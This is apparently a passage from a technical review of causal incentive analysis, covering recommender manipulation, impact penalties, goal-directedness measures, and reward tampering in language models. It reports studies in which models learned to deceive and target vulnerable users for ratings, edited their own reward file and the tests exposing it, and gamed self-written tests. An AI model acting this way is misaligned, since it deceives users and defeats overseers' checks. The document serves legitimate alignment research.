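A system that maximises clicks shows a user a conspiracy video today because it makes tomorrow's conspiracy video more attractive to her. The path-specific score is calculated with her interest in conspiracy videos fixed at 0.5, so news scores higher than the conspiracy video.

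In the causal diagram, step 3 removes the arrows from the action and from the robust state into later delicate states. No directed path then leads from the action to the delicate state, so the theorem for single decisions rules out an instrumental control incentive on it. In the real environment, the action and the robust state can still affect later delicate states, but the relevant diagram, as with Q-learning and off switches, shows the problem the agent learns to solve.

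### Why designers need a simulator

No experiment can measure a path-specific effect without further assumptions, unless the effect takes a single step. Suppose that clicking on today's video both keeps a viewer on the site and shapes her interests. To count the first effect and exclude the second, the designers need to know what would happen if she stayed on the site as though she had clicked while her interests developed as though she hadn't. A simulator can combine these two conditions, although no real viewer can be in both.

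Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the delicate state:

- A policy baseline simulates how the state would develop if the agent followed a trusted policy. They consider this the most principled option, but it requires a good model of the whole system.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how the state tends to change by itself.
- A fixed state assumes that it stays as it is now. This is reasonable if the designers can record the current state and expect little change.

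Whichever they choose, the estimate must not depend on the action the agent is considering, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

Several earlier proposals are special cases of path-specific objectives. Current-reward-function optimisation holds the reward function fixed, and a frozen model of a user's preferences holds those preferences fixed. The counterfactual reward function uses a policy baseline. Decoupled approval does too, with the agent's own policy as the trusted policy, but it samples from that policy separately. All of these proposals therefore assume that the delicate state is stable, which Farquhar and colleagues say earlier papers had not acknowledged.

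### A person on the path

The first experiment is a small decision problem in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay where they are. While they are on the path, the short way is worth nothing to it, so it goes the long way. If they are already in the river, it takes the short way. The researchers also calculated a score that subtracts 11 for barging, which the agents did not see:

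| Agent | What it does | Ordinary reward | Reward with the barging penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long way, but takes the short way after barging by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

This is a direct test but an easy one, because the researchers wrote the whole environment and the optimal policies follow from its rules. They acknowledge that in such a simple case they could also have trained the agent with the barging penalty. Their method is meant for states where nobody knows what penalty to write.

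The path-specific agent does not try to protect the person. It would take the long route just as readily if doing so also knocked somebody into the water, as long as this did not affect the reward.

### When the opinion changes anyway

The video site has the same problem. Suppose a second viewer clicks on news with probability 0.6 and on conspiracy videos with an initial probability of 0.7. Once the site has shown him a conspiracy video, the probability that he clicks on another rises to 0.9.

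| Today's video | Expected clicks | Path-specific score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 |
| Conspiracy | 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 |

Under either objective, the site shows him the conspiracy video and his interest rises to 0.9. The path-specific objective does not reward the system for this rise, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on his interest. It shows the video because he already likes it. If the designers use the fixed-state method and update the fixed state every day, tomorrow's calculation will start from 0.9 and favour conspiracy videos even more strongly.

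Farquhar and colleagues note that the content that most interests a user, given their current view of the world, may also be the content that would radicalise them. They draw on a 2021 analysis by Armstrong and Gorman, which found that an agent might systematically influence a variable that carries information about the agent's utility, even without an incentive to do so.

Whether political opinions are stable is therefore an empirical question. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that they may be fairly stable, since people already live among many competing attempts to persuade them. They add that one bad example can show a state is unstable, while proving stability seems hard. The method prevented the change in the first viewer's case but made no difference in the second's, so a designer would have to know how many users resemble each.

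### Recommenders that change their own users

A recommender can raise its score by making better recommendations or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied the second possibility. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in the data it will receive later.

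Farquhar and colleagues reused their simulated content platform, which works as follows:

- A neural network sees what type of user has arrived and picks a type of article. It earns 1 if the user clicks.
- Users who click become more loyal, so users of that type visit more often.
- Users become more interested in whatever the network shows them, whether or not they click.
- The network learns from each batch of recommendations by gradient descent.
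- Every few steps, population-based training replaces the worst networks with copies of the best.

The last step can create an incentive that gradient descent alone does not. Gradient descent improves a network's choice for the current user. Population-based training compares the networks' results, and a network does better if its earlier recommendations have left it with loyal users whose tastes are predictable. Copying the best-performing networks therefore favours those that change their users, although nobody wrote this into the reward.

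Krueger and colleagues found that networks under strong selection of this kind did improve their performance by changing their users. They also built simple "unit tests" to show whether a learning algorithm exploits such changes. Q-learning and algorithms with an outer training loop sometimes failed these tests, but passed when the researchers used context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that another learner gets the users it has changed.

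These experiments directly tested an analysis of incentives, but the researchers did not derive that analysis from a causal influence diagram. Their finding matters to anyone who draws one, because a diagram of a single recommendation has no path from today's article to tomorrow's clicks and would miss an incentive that comes from the outer training loop.

### Path-specific objectives on the same platform

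Farquhar and colleagues drew a diagram of the platform. They treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they thought a company may earn loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to change users' preferences. They then changed the score that population-based training uses to compare networks, computing it as if preferences had followed one of the three baselines. For the policy baseline, they simulated how preferences would develop under random recommendations.

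The simulation had ten types of user, ten types of article and 20 copies of the environment. Training lasted 2,000 steps, with a round of selection every ten steps, and the researchers repeated the training with 100 random seeds. Each recommendation changed preferences only slightly, at a rate of 0.003, while the rate for loyalty was 0.03.

All three path-specific versions slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as much as before, and the calculation added less than 15% to training time. Farquhar and colleagues plot the drift as curves but give no figures for its size.

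Preferences still drifted under every method. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users in this simulation always become more interested in what they see. Accurate recommendations caused more, because an accurate system keeps showing each user the same topic.

Context swapping slowed learning at the start, so preferences initially drifted less. Later it made the networks more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting more. Context swapping also weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because each network eventually returns to an environment it has already changed.

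This experiment directly tests a prediction from a causal influence diagram. The researchers trained the same kind of network with and without the path from preferences to the selection score, and removing the path reduced the drift. Loyalty, which still had a path to the score, changed as before. But the result comes from a simulation in which the researchers knew every arrow in the diagram and could calculate what users' preferences would otherwise have been. It provides no evidence about how readily real people's tastes change.

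To use the method on a real platform, a company would have to choose the graph's variables, observe something about its users' beliefs, and estimate how those beliefs would have developed without its recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues also say that deciding what to treat as delicate is ethically complicated.

### Penalising the change itself

A designer who cares about the second viewer could use an impact penalty, which penalises the agent for changing him, whatever its reason. Researchers developed impact penalties separately from causal influence diagrams.

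One of the best known is attainable utility preservation. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty proportional to

Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and Q_i is how well the agent could then achieve an auxiliary goal i. If the agent's best possible score on an auxiliary goal would be 2 after pushing a box into a corner but 5 after doing nothing, that goal contributes 3 to the penalty. The agent therefore prefers actions that preserve its ability to achieve other goals. In small gridworlds, the penalty made agents avoid damaging side effects even when the researchers generated the auxiliary goals at random.

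Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tested the method in SafeLife, a set of larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, they report that a single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to complete its task while avoiding many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

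These results are indirect evidence. They show that training can reduce side effects that an analysis of instrumental control incentives would leave out, but they don't test whether such an analysis is correct.

Impact penalties and path-specific objectives also fail in different ways. A penalty on changes to a user's opinion adds an arrow from the opinion to the agent's reward. If the penalty measures any departure from the user's current opinion, the agent gains by preventing a friend from changing the user's mind. Comparing the outcome of each action with the outcome of doing nothing reduces this problem, because the friend would have had the same influence anyway. But attainable utility preservation penalizes a change only if it affects the agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals, and a user's coming to believe conspiracy theories might not. A path-specific agent has no incentive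 to keep the opinion fixed, but it may still change the opinion harmfully as a side effect.

Uncertainty about later rewards can also make an agent avoid some side effects, as Everitt and colleagues suggest in the reward-tampering paper. The agent that keeps the diamond within reach is an example. Such uncertainty protects only the things the agent thinks its users might later ask for.

### Language models trained on user feedback

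When a chatbot learns from its users' ratings, there is a causal path from its reply, through the user's beliefs or mood, to its reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what language models learn in this situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users. The settings included therapy-style conversations and help with bookings.

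The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. In the booking setting, for example, a model could earn a good rating by telling the user that a failed booking had succeeded. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Further safety training, or using another model to filter out bad replies during training, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

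These models manipulated the users whose ratings would improve in response. This targeting is the most informative result for distinguishing means from side effects. It is what one would expect if training had reinforced influence over the user as a means to reward, whereas manipulation that was a by-product of a general change in style would probably appear with most users.

This experiment is an indirect test of the causal analysis, because the researchers set out to study a perverse incentive but did not derive their predictions from a causal influence diagram. The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't establish how many real people would respond the same way. A direct test would train a second group of models on ratings that the conversation could not influence, such as ratings from a fixed model of what each user wanted beforehand, and check whether the targeting disappeared.

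## Whether trained systems have the incentives in their diagrams, 2022 to 2026

The language models that learned to single out vulnerable users behaved as one would expect from a diagram of their training. The incentive theorems don't guarantee this, because they concern optimal policies. A trained neural network may be far from optimal, or may be good at something other than earning reward. Since 2022, researchers have tried to narrow this gap between the theorems and trained systems in several papers. Most of the papers come from people in the Causal Incentives Working Group, a collaboration that uses causal models to study agents and their incentives, and Everitt co-wrote all the main ones.

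### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner set out the objection in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Applied to causal influence diagrams, it has four steps:

1. Incentive theorems describe policies that maximise expected reward.
2. During training, the reward determines how the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters. The network itself need not represent reward or aim for it.
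3. These adjustments strengthen only behaviour that the network has tried.
4. A network can therefore do well throughout training and still pass up a chance to tamper that an optimal policy would take.

The choice between "work" and "tamper" in the research on decoupled approval illustrates step 3. In ordinary approval training, the agent receives a rating of 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers. The average update favours tampering, but only because it includes the steps on which the agent tampers. If the agent initially tampers one time in a million, it has at most a 10% chance of tampering at all in 100,000 steps. In runs where it never tampers, every update makes working slightly more likely. Most of the trained agents therefore never tamper, although the optimal policy always does.

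Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would rather have the reward than the pizza. This definition refers only to behaviour, so experimenters can test whether a trained agent meets it by offering the agent that choice.

A network can also learn the wrong goal. Suppose that in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the goal area is in the top right corner throughout training. A network that pushes diamonds to the goal area earns the same reward as one that pushes them to the top right corner. If the designers later move the goal area, the second network still competently pushes diamonds into the corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Di Langosco et al. and Shah et al. both published papers on it in 2022.

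Goal misgeneralisation is a separate problem from the one in Turner's essay, where the agent never discovers tampering and so falls short of the optimal policy in training. The agent that goes to the corner follows an optimal policy in training, so the incentive theorems apply to it there, but they don't determine what it does after the goal area moves.

### What the objection leaves standing

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay's objection to policy-gradient methods that use no explicit model of the environment, such as PPO and REINFORCE. The objection does not apply to agents that plan by computing the reward of possible futures, such as AIXI and the current-reward-function optimisers. But developers use policy-gradient methods to train language models, so it still applies to some of the most important systems.

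People disagree about how many other algorithms it covers. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, the writer Gwern argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward. The poster wanted proofs or experiments to settle the matter.

Even if a network does not aim for reward, defenders of incentive analysis can still treat an incentive as the direction in which training pushes the network. Policy-gradient updates raise expected reward on average, so if a network sometimes influences a user's opinion and receives more reward as a result, training makes that behaviour more common, whatever the network's goal is.

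The apple-collecting experiment in REALab supports this reply, since agents tampered less often when they trained with decoupled approval. Throwing a register raised the rating of the action an agent had just taken, which can explain why the ordinary approval agents learned to do it without supposing that they wanted high readings.

However, this reply weakens the predictions. Training can strengthen a behaviour only after the network has tried it, and only while training continues. *Two notions of a goal*, another forum essay, distinguishes an agent with a training cut-off, which stops learning when its developers deploy it, from a continual learner, which learns while it acts. Training still pushes a recommender that updates every night to use the paths in its diagram, but a frozen copy keeps the habits it already has.

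### Finding agents by experiment

If an incentive can belong to the training process and not to the network, an analyst has to know which system the decision node represents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to identify it, based on defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them. The definition excludes a rock that happens to block a pipe, since the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

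A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room got cold. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

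Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it sometimes slides the opposite way. Its chance of finding the cheese depends on the ice and on where the cheese is likely to be:

| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
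| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A mouse that has time to learn about each change will switch sides when either probability changes. To represent this, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a second node for its mechanism, the rule for how the variable depends on its causes. They change one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed. If the mouse's decision rule responds to a change in the ice mechanism, they draw an arrow from that mechanism to the decision rule.

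The experimenters then cut connections to separate goals from means. If they make finding the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. Finding the cheese has no effects in the model, so the mouse's response to changes in the cheese can't be due to anything downstream, and the algorithm labels finding the cheese as the utility. It labels a variable as a decision if the variable's mechanism responds to such changes but stops responding once the variable has no effects.

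Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent.
- Agents know about every change to a mechanism and respond optimally.
- When several policies are equally good, an agent always chooses by the same fixed order of preference.
- Apart from decisions, no variable's mechanism adapts for the sake of what happens downstream.
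- The experimenters can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its causes.

As in the proof for instrumental control incentives, every variable on a path from a decision to a utility copies the one before it, so the agent earns 1 by choosing 1. The experimenters then reverse the last step, and an optimal agent switches to 0, which reveals the connection. If they cut the decision off from its effects, all choices are equally good, and the agent doesn't switch because it breaks ties by a fixed order of preference.

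The theorem thus assumes optimal behaviour, as the incentive theorems do. But experimenters can run the experiments on any system they can modify, and a system that fails to adapt provides evidence against the proposed diagram. For a training process, each change to a mechanism may require a new training run, so the method takes much less computation in a gridworld than for a large language model. Kenton and colleagues applied the method to worked examples.

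One of these examples exposed a problem with earlier incentive analyses. *Agent Incentives* had proposed rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted from the user's original opinions. If engineers train the click model on past users, a change in how people react to posts will change the model's predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. An ordinary causal influence diagram can't show this dependence between mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if no mechanism other than the agents' decision rules responds to another.

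The results also depend on which variables the experimenters include. If they leave out the real utility, the algorithm may label the variables that affect it as utilities. The algorithm also makes mistakes when agents have the same utility. In one example, a robot helps a person whose preferences it has to infer, and the algorithm treats the two as one agent.

### What robust agents must have learned

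A system that adapts during training may still not know enough to exploit a path in its diagram. For example, a recommender that has never learned how users' opinions affect clicks can't plan to get more clicks by changing those opinions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned such connections if it performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment.

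Their theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision and knows how the environment has changed, but can't retrain. The changes include fixing a variable at some value, shifting or flipping its value, and picking one of several such changes at random with chosen probabilities. If the agent chooses optimally after every such change, someone who can observe its policies can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility.

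The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In the sprinkler example, the grass is healthy with probability 0.9 when the sprinkler is on and 0.1 when it is off. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether the grass is healthy, without seeing the grass or the sprinkler. The experimenters turn the sprinkler on, then leave the grass alone with probability q and kill it otherwise. The grass is then healthy with probability 0.9q, so an optimal agent guesses "healthy" only if q is above 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. An observer who finds this switching point can recover the 0.9 by dividing 0.5 by it.

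With the sprinkler off, the experimenters leave the grass alone with probability q and otherwise replace it with healthy turf. The agent now switches at the same value of q, but in the opposite direction, from which the experimenters can infer that the grass would be healthy with probability 0.1. Comparing the two results shows that the sprinkler affects the grass. The general proof uses many such mixtures to recover relationships among variables that the agent may never observe.

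Richens and Everitt also proved a version for imperfect agents. If an agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, the errors in the reconstructed model grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, though weak causal connections may be impossible to recover. They measured how the errors depended on δ in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables.

The theorem applies only when the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, and even then it has rare exceptions. For example, the agent has no reason to respond to a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average.

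A more serious limit is that the theorem assumes the agent's decision does not affect any environmental variable that influences its utility. Guessing the state of the grass meets this condition, but showing a user a post that changes their opinion does not. An instrumental control incentive on the opinion requires a path from the decision through the opinion to utility, which the theorem excludes. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases. A later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, addresses that extension.

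The theorem doesn't solve goal misgeneralisation either. It assumes the agent still earns high utility after the environment changes, which isn't true of the agent that takes diamonds to the wrong corner. The theorem does suggest that a system that robustly pursues some other goal must know the causes relevant to that goal.

Designers can also give an agent a causal model from the start. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes agents that plan without observing the full state of the world or knowing how the environment has changed. Such an agent keeps probabilities for both the state and the possible changes, which its causal model represents as interventions. The paper proves that standard planning methods still apply when the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The objection about reward as a training signal is weaker for such an agent, because it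 computes its actions from an explicit objective.

### Pursuing many goals in one environment

The next theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), does cover agents that influence the world. It concerns agents that can be given different goals in the same environment. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one room and then another, or a choice between two such sequences.

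They assume that the agent sees the whole state and has at least two actions, that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that every state can be reached from every other. They also assume that for every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Under these conditions, someone with access only to the agent's policy can estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

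√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent achieves at least half the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 101 and 0.01 when n is 10,001. So an agent that often fails must still have learned an accurate model if it can pursue very long sequences of goals.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. Suppose a lever turns on a light with an unknown probability. We tell the agent to pull the lever 100 times and let it choose in advance whether to succeed if the light comes on at most k times or if it comes on more than k times. A good agent chooses the more likely option. If its choice changes when k is around 70, the probability is about 0.7. More pulls give a more precise estimate, just as more tosses give a better estimate of a coin's bias.

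A second theorem shows that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned a model. Richens and colleagues constructed a policy that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities can't be inferred from the policy. A myopic agent could still learn a model for other reasons.

The method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents trained on increasingly long records of random behaviour. The experiment was repeated ten times with new training data. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. Even so, the method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. These results are direct evidence for the theorem in a small environment, and show that the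 method can tolerate uneven performance.

The result partly narrows the gap between diagrams and trained systems. A capable recommender that could observe its users' opinions would need to know how the posts it recommends change them. But real opinions are hidden, and the theorem does not cover hidden states. Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Knowing how to change an opinion also doesn't give the agent a reason to do so.

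### Measuring goal-directedness

To find out whether an agent's behaviour fits a particular goal, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well the goal predicts what the agent does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, has three steps:

1. For each level of success at the goal, find the most random policy that achieves it.
2. Choose the one that best predicts the agent's actual behaviour.
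3. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats every action as equally likely.

A prediction's accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the action taken. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives probability 0.8 to moving towards the cheese, and its accuracy is 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin-flip prediction has an accuracy of ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese, or always away from it, scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

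An agent always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. If every route from the agent's decisions to a target passes through intermediate variables, its score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the target. This could help evaluators detect an agent's long-term goal from its near-term effects. The result does not apply to user opinions in the recommender example, because posts also affect clicks directly.

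MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent must reach a goal while a wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. Goal-directedness fell towards 0 as they increased the share of random actions in optimal policies from 10% to 90%. They then enlarged the goal area from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for the true reward fell, because the goal had become easier to reach by accident. When they searched for the reward function that best explained the policy's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares.

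The measure can't detect goal misgeneralisation from behaviour in training. If the goal area is always in the top right corner, an agent that takes diamonds there could be aiming for either the goal area or the corner. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that observing behaviour after interventions might distinguish a true goal from one that correlates with it, but they leave this to future work.

The choice of variables also affects the score. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. An agent may also score low because the chosen variables leave out the one it is pursuing. These problems partly support the claim in the title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025).

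### Language models in a world of blocks

A language model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) separated the two with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

If random choices produce a 15 cm tower, full use of the model's abilities would produce a 17 cm tower, and the model builds a 16.5 cm tower, its goal-directedness is 0.75. To estimate what full use would achieve, the researchers tested each ability separately, then simulated a model that used every ability in the larger task as well as the real model had in the separate tests.

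They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model attempted every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks:

| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gathering | Measure blocks with a noisy instrument and build the tallest tower of two | No model appeared fully goal-directed |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Several models were fully goal-directed |
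| Plan and execute | Build those two towers despite distractions and occasional random moves | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high, though neither did the task perfectly |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance | No model appeared fully goal-directed |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed overall. Their scores on the information-gathering and combined tasks were so close to full that the researchers couldn't be certain either model fell short.

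The models failed most clearly at measuring the blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its ability.

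The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks. The order was also similar when the researchers counted the measurements each model took or checked whether it rebuilt a collapsed tower, although some Gemini models were exceptions. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model. However, all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies.

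These tests are only indirectly relevant to causal influence diagrams. They measure how hard a model works towards a goal in its prompt, which may differ from what training rewarded. A model may stop measuring early out of a habit of giving short answers, which developers sometimes train deliberately. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the incentives in a diagram of its training, and a high score doesn't show that it would tamper with a reward.

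### When a diagram should predict behaviour

Consider again a recommender whose diagram has a path from its posts through users' opinions to clicks. Suppose changing opinions really does increase total clicks, and the diagram correctly represents the problem that the training algorithm solves. Whether the trained system exploits the path still depends on how it was built:

- A system that plans with an explicit model should exploit it once the model includes the effect of posts on opinions, provided it plans far enough ahead to count the later clicks.
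- A system that engineers train with policy gradients should learn to exploit it if it sometimes shows posts that change opinions and the later clicks count towards the reward for those posts. If it never tries such posts, or if each post earns credit only for its own click, the prediction may fail.
- A frozen network should continue to exploit the path if it learned to do so in training and its new users resemble the old ones. If they differ, goal misgeneralisation can make its behaviour depart from the diagram in either direction.

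When the path is missing, training does not reward the system for changing opinions as a means to clicks. But a network may have learned the behaviour earlier, under a reward that did depend on opinions. If the engineers then remove the path and stop training, the behaviour remains. If they continue training, it should fade only if it lowers the network's reward under the new design.

Kenton and colleagues' definition suggests a way to tell these cases apart. In a simulator, engineers could reverse the effect of opinions on clicks, so that polarised users click less, and add this change to the recommender's input. If the network stops polarising users without retraining, it was adapting its choices to their consequences. If it stops only after retraining, the incentive belonged to the training process, and the network was repeating behaviour that training had reinforced.

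## Reward tampering tested in language models, 2024 to 2026

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program or another model can grade, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. If the model can edit files and run commands, it may be able to reach parts of the grading process. The diagram from the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld then carries over fairly directly:

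| Part of the diagram | In the gridworld | In a language model trained on coding tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State of the world | Positions of rocks and diamonds | The program the model wrote and what it really does |
| Implemented reward function | Numbers on two tiles | The tests, the scoring script, or a grading model and its instructions |
| Input to the reward function | A view of the goal area | The submitted code, its output, log files and the model's account of its work |
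| User's feedback | The user resets the numbers | Ratings used to train a grading model, and developers' corrections to the tests |

A model that rewrites the tests tampers with the reward function, and one that falsifies a log the scoring script reads tampers with that function's input. A model whose poor program happens to pass an incomplete set of tests has tampered with neither. This is still reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define in their 2025 paper on MONA as earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it.

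The analyst also has to check whether the diagram's arrows lead from the file a model can edit to its reward. A scoring file in the model's working folder may be the one that training uses, or only a copy. Editing a copy doesn't change the reward, although it may still reveal what the model has learned to do.

### From flattery to the reward file

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that learns easy ways of gaming its reward will go on to tamper with the reward itself. They trained language models on a series of tasks with exploitable grading. In the early tasks, a model could earn more reward by agreeing with a user's politics or praising poor work, and in a later one, by altering a checklist that determined its score. The final task gave the model access to a mock-up of its own training code, including the file that computed its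 reward. The researchers did not train the models on this task and used it only to test whether they would tamper with their reward.

The model trained on the whole series altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In seven of those cases it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, never altered its reward in 100,000 attempts, so its true rate is very probably below 3 in 100,000. When the researchers retrained a model not to game the early tasks, it still tampered, but less often.

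This is an indirect test, since nobody derived the prediction from a causal influence diagram. A diagram of the final task would be the same for both models, because both could access the file. They behaved differently because of what they had learned earlier.

The result bears on Turner's objection that training can't strengthen a behaviour the network never tries. A model that tampers once in 730 attempts would do so about 137 times in 100,000. If those edits raised the reward used in training, the algorithm would have plenty of examples to reinforce. Training on flattery and checklists can therefore lead a model to try the behaviour, which is assumed in an incentive analysis. The tampering rate was still very low, even though the setting was built to make tampering possible.

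### Approval one step at a time

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) is the closest thing to a test of a causal incentive analysis in language models. Farquhar and colleagues published it at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get the high reward.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows it. At step i, the agent maximises the expected value of

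r(s_i, a_i) + γ · r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² · r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …

A MONA agent maximises only

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but the foresight has to come from the overseer. Approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Otherwise, a plan that the overseer did not understand could earn approval just by succeeding.

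Decoupled approval also used myopic optimisation, but it protected the rating by having the overseer rate an action drawn separately from the one the agent took. A MONA agent is rated on the action it takes, so it can still gain by deceiving the overseer within a single step.

Farquhar and colleagues drew causal influence diagrams of ordinary training and of MONA. In the ordinary diagram, a path runs from the action through the next state and all later states to every later reward. In MONA's diagram, the current action is not chosen to maximise later rewards. The path test for single decisions therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on any later state or reward, but the incentives on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval remain.

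The diagrams play a modest part in the paper. They restate an argument about how credit passes back through an episode, and that argument takes up far more of the text. The theorem is also slightly too strong, since it states that an ordinary agent has an incentive on every later state, while the path test shows only that such incentives are possible. The paper's informal definition of an incentive, that the agent would do better by controlling a variable directly, describes value of control instead. None of this affects the prediction about the missing path, which is the prediction the experiments test.

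The diagram leaves out one route. It treats each step as a separate decision, but a single network makes all of them, so an update that improves the network's second step may also change how it behaves in the first.

### Tests that are too easy

In the first environment, a language model agent turned a programming problem into ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. The agent was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, trained with a policy-gradient method. Another copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the problem. The code earned a reward for the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

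This is the same path as in the gridworld, A1 → Θ2 → R2, where the first action writes part of the reward function for the second step. Unlike the agent on the number tiles, the model has permission to write it, and the designers object only to how it might use that permission.

The rating of the tests counted for a tenth as much as the reward for the code. With invented scores and no length penalty, the trade-off looks like this:

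| Tests the agent writes | Rating of the tests, after weighting | Reward for the code | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varied | 0.095 | 0.70 | 0.795 |
| One easy case, repeated | 0.090 | 1.00 | 1.090 |

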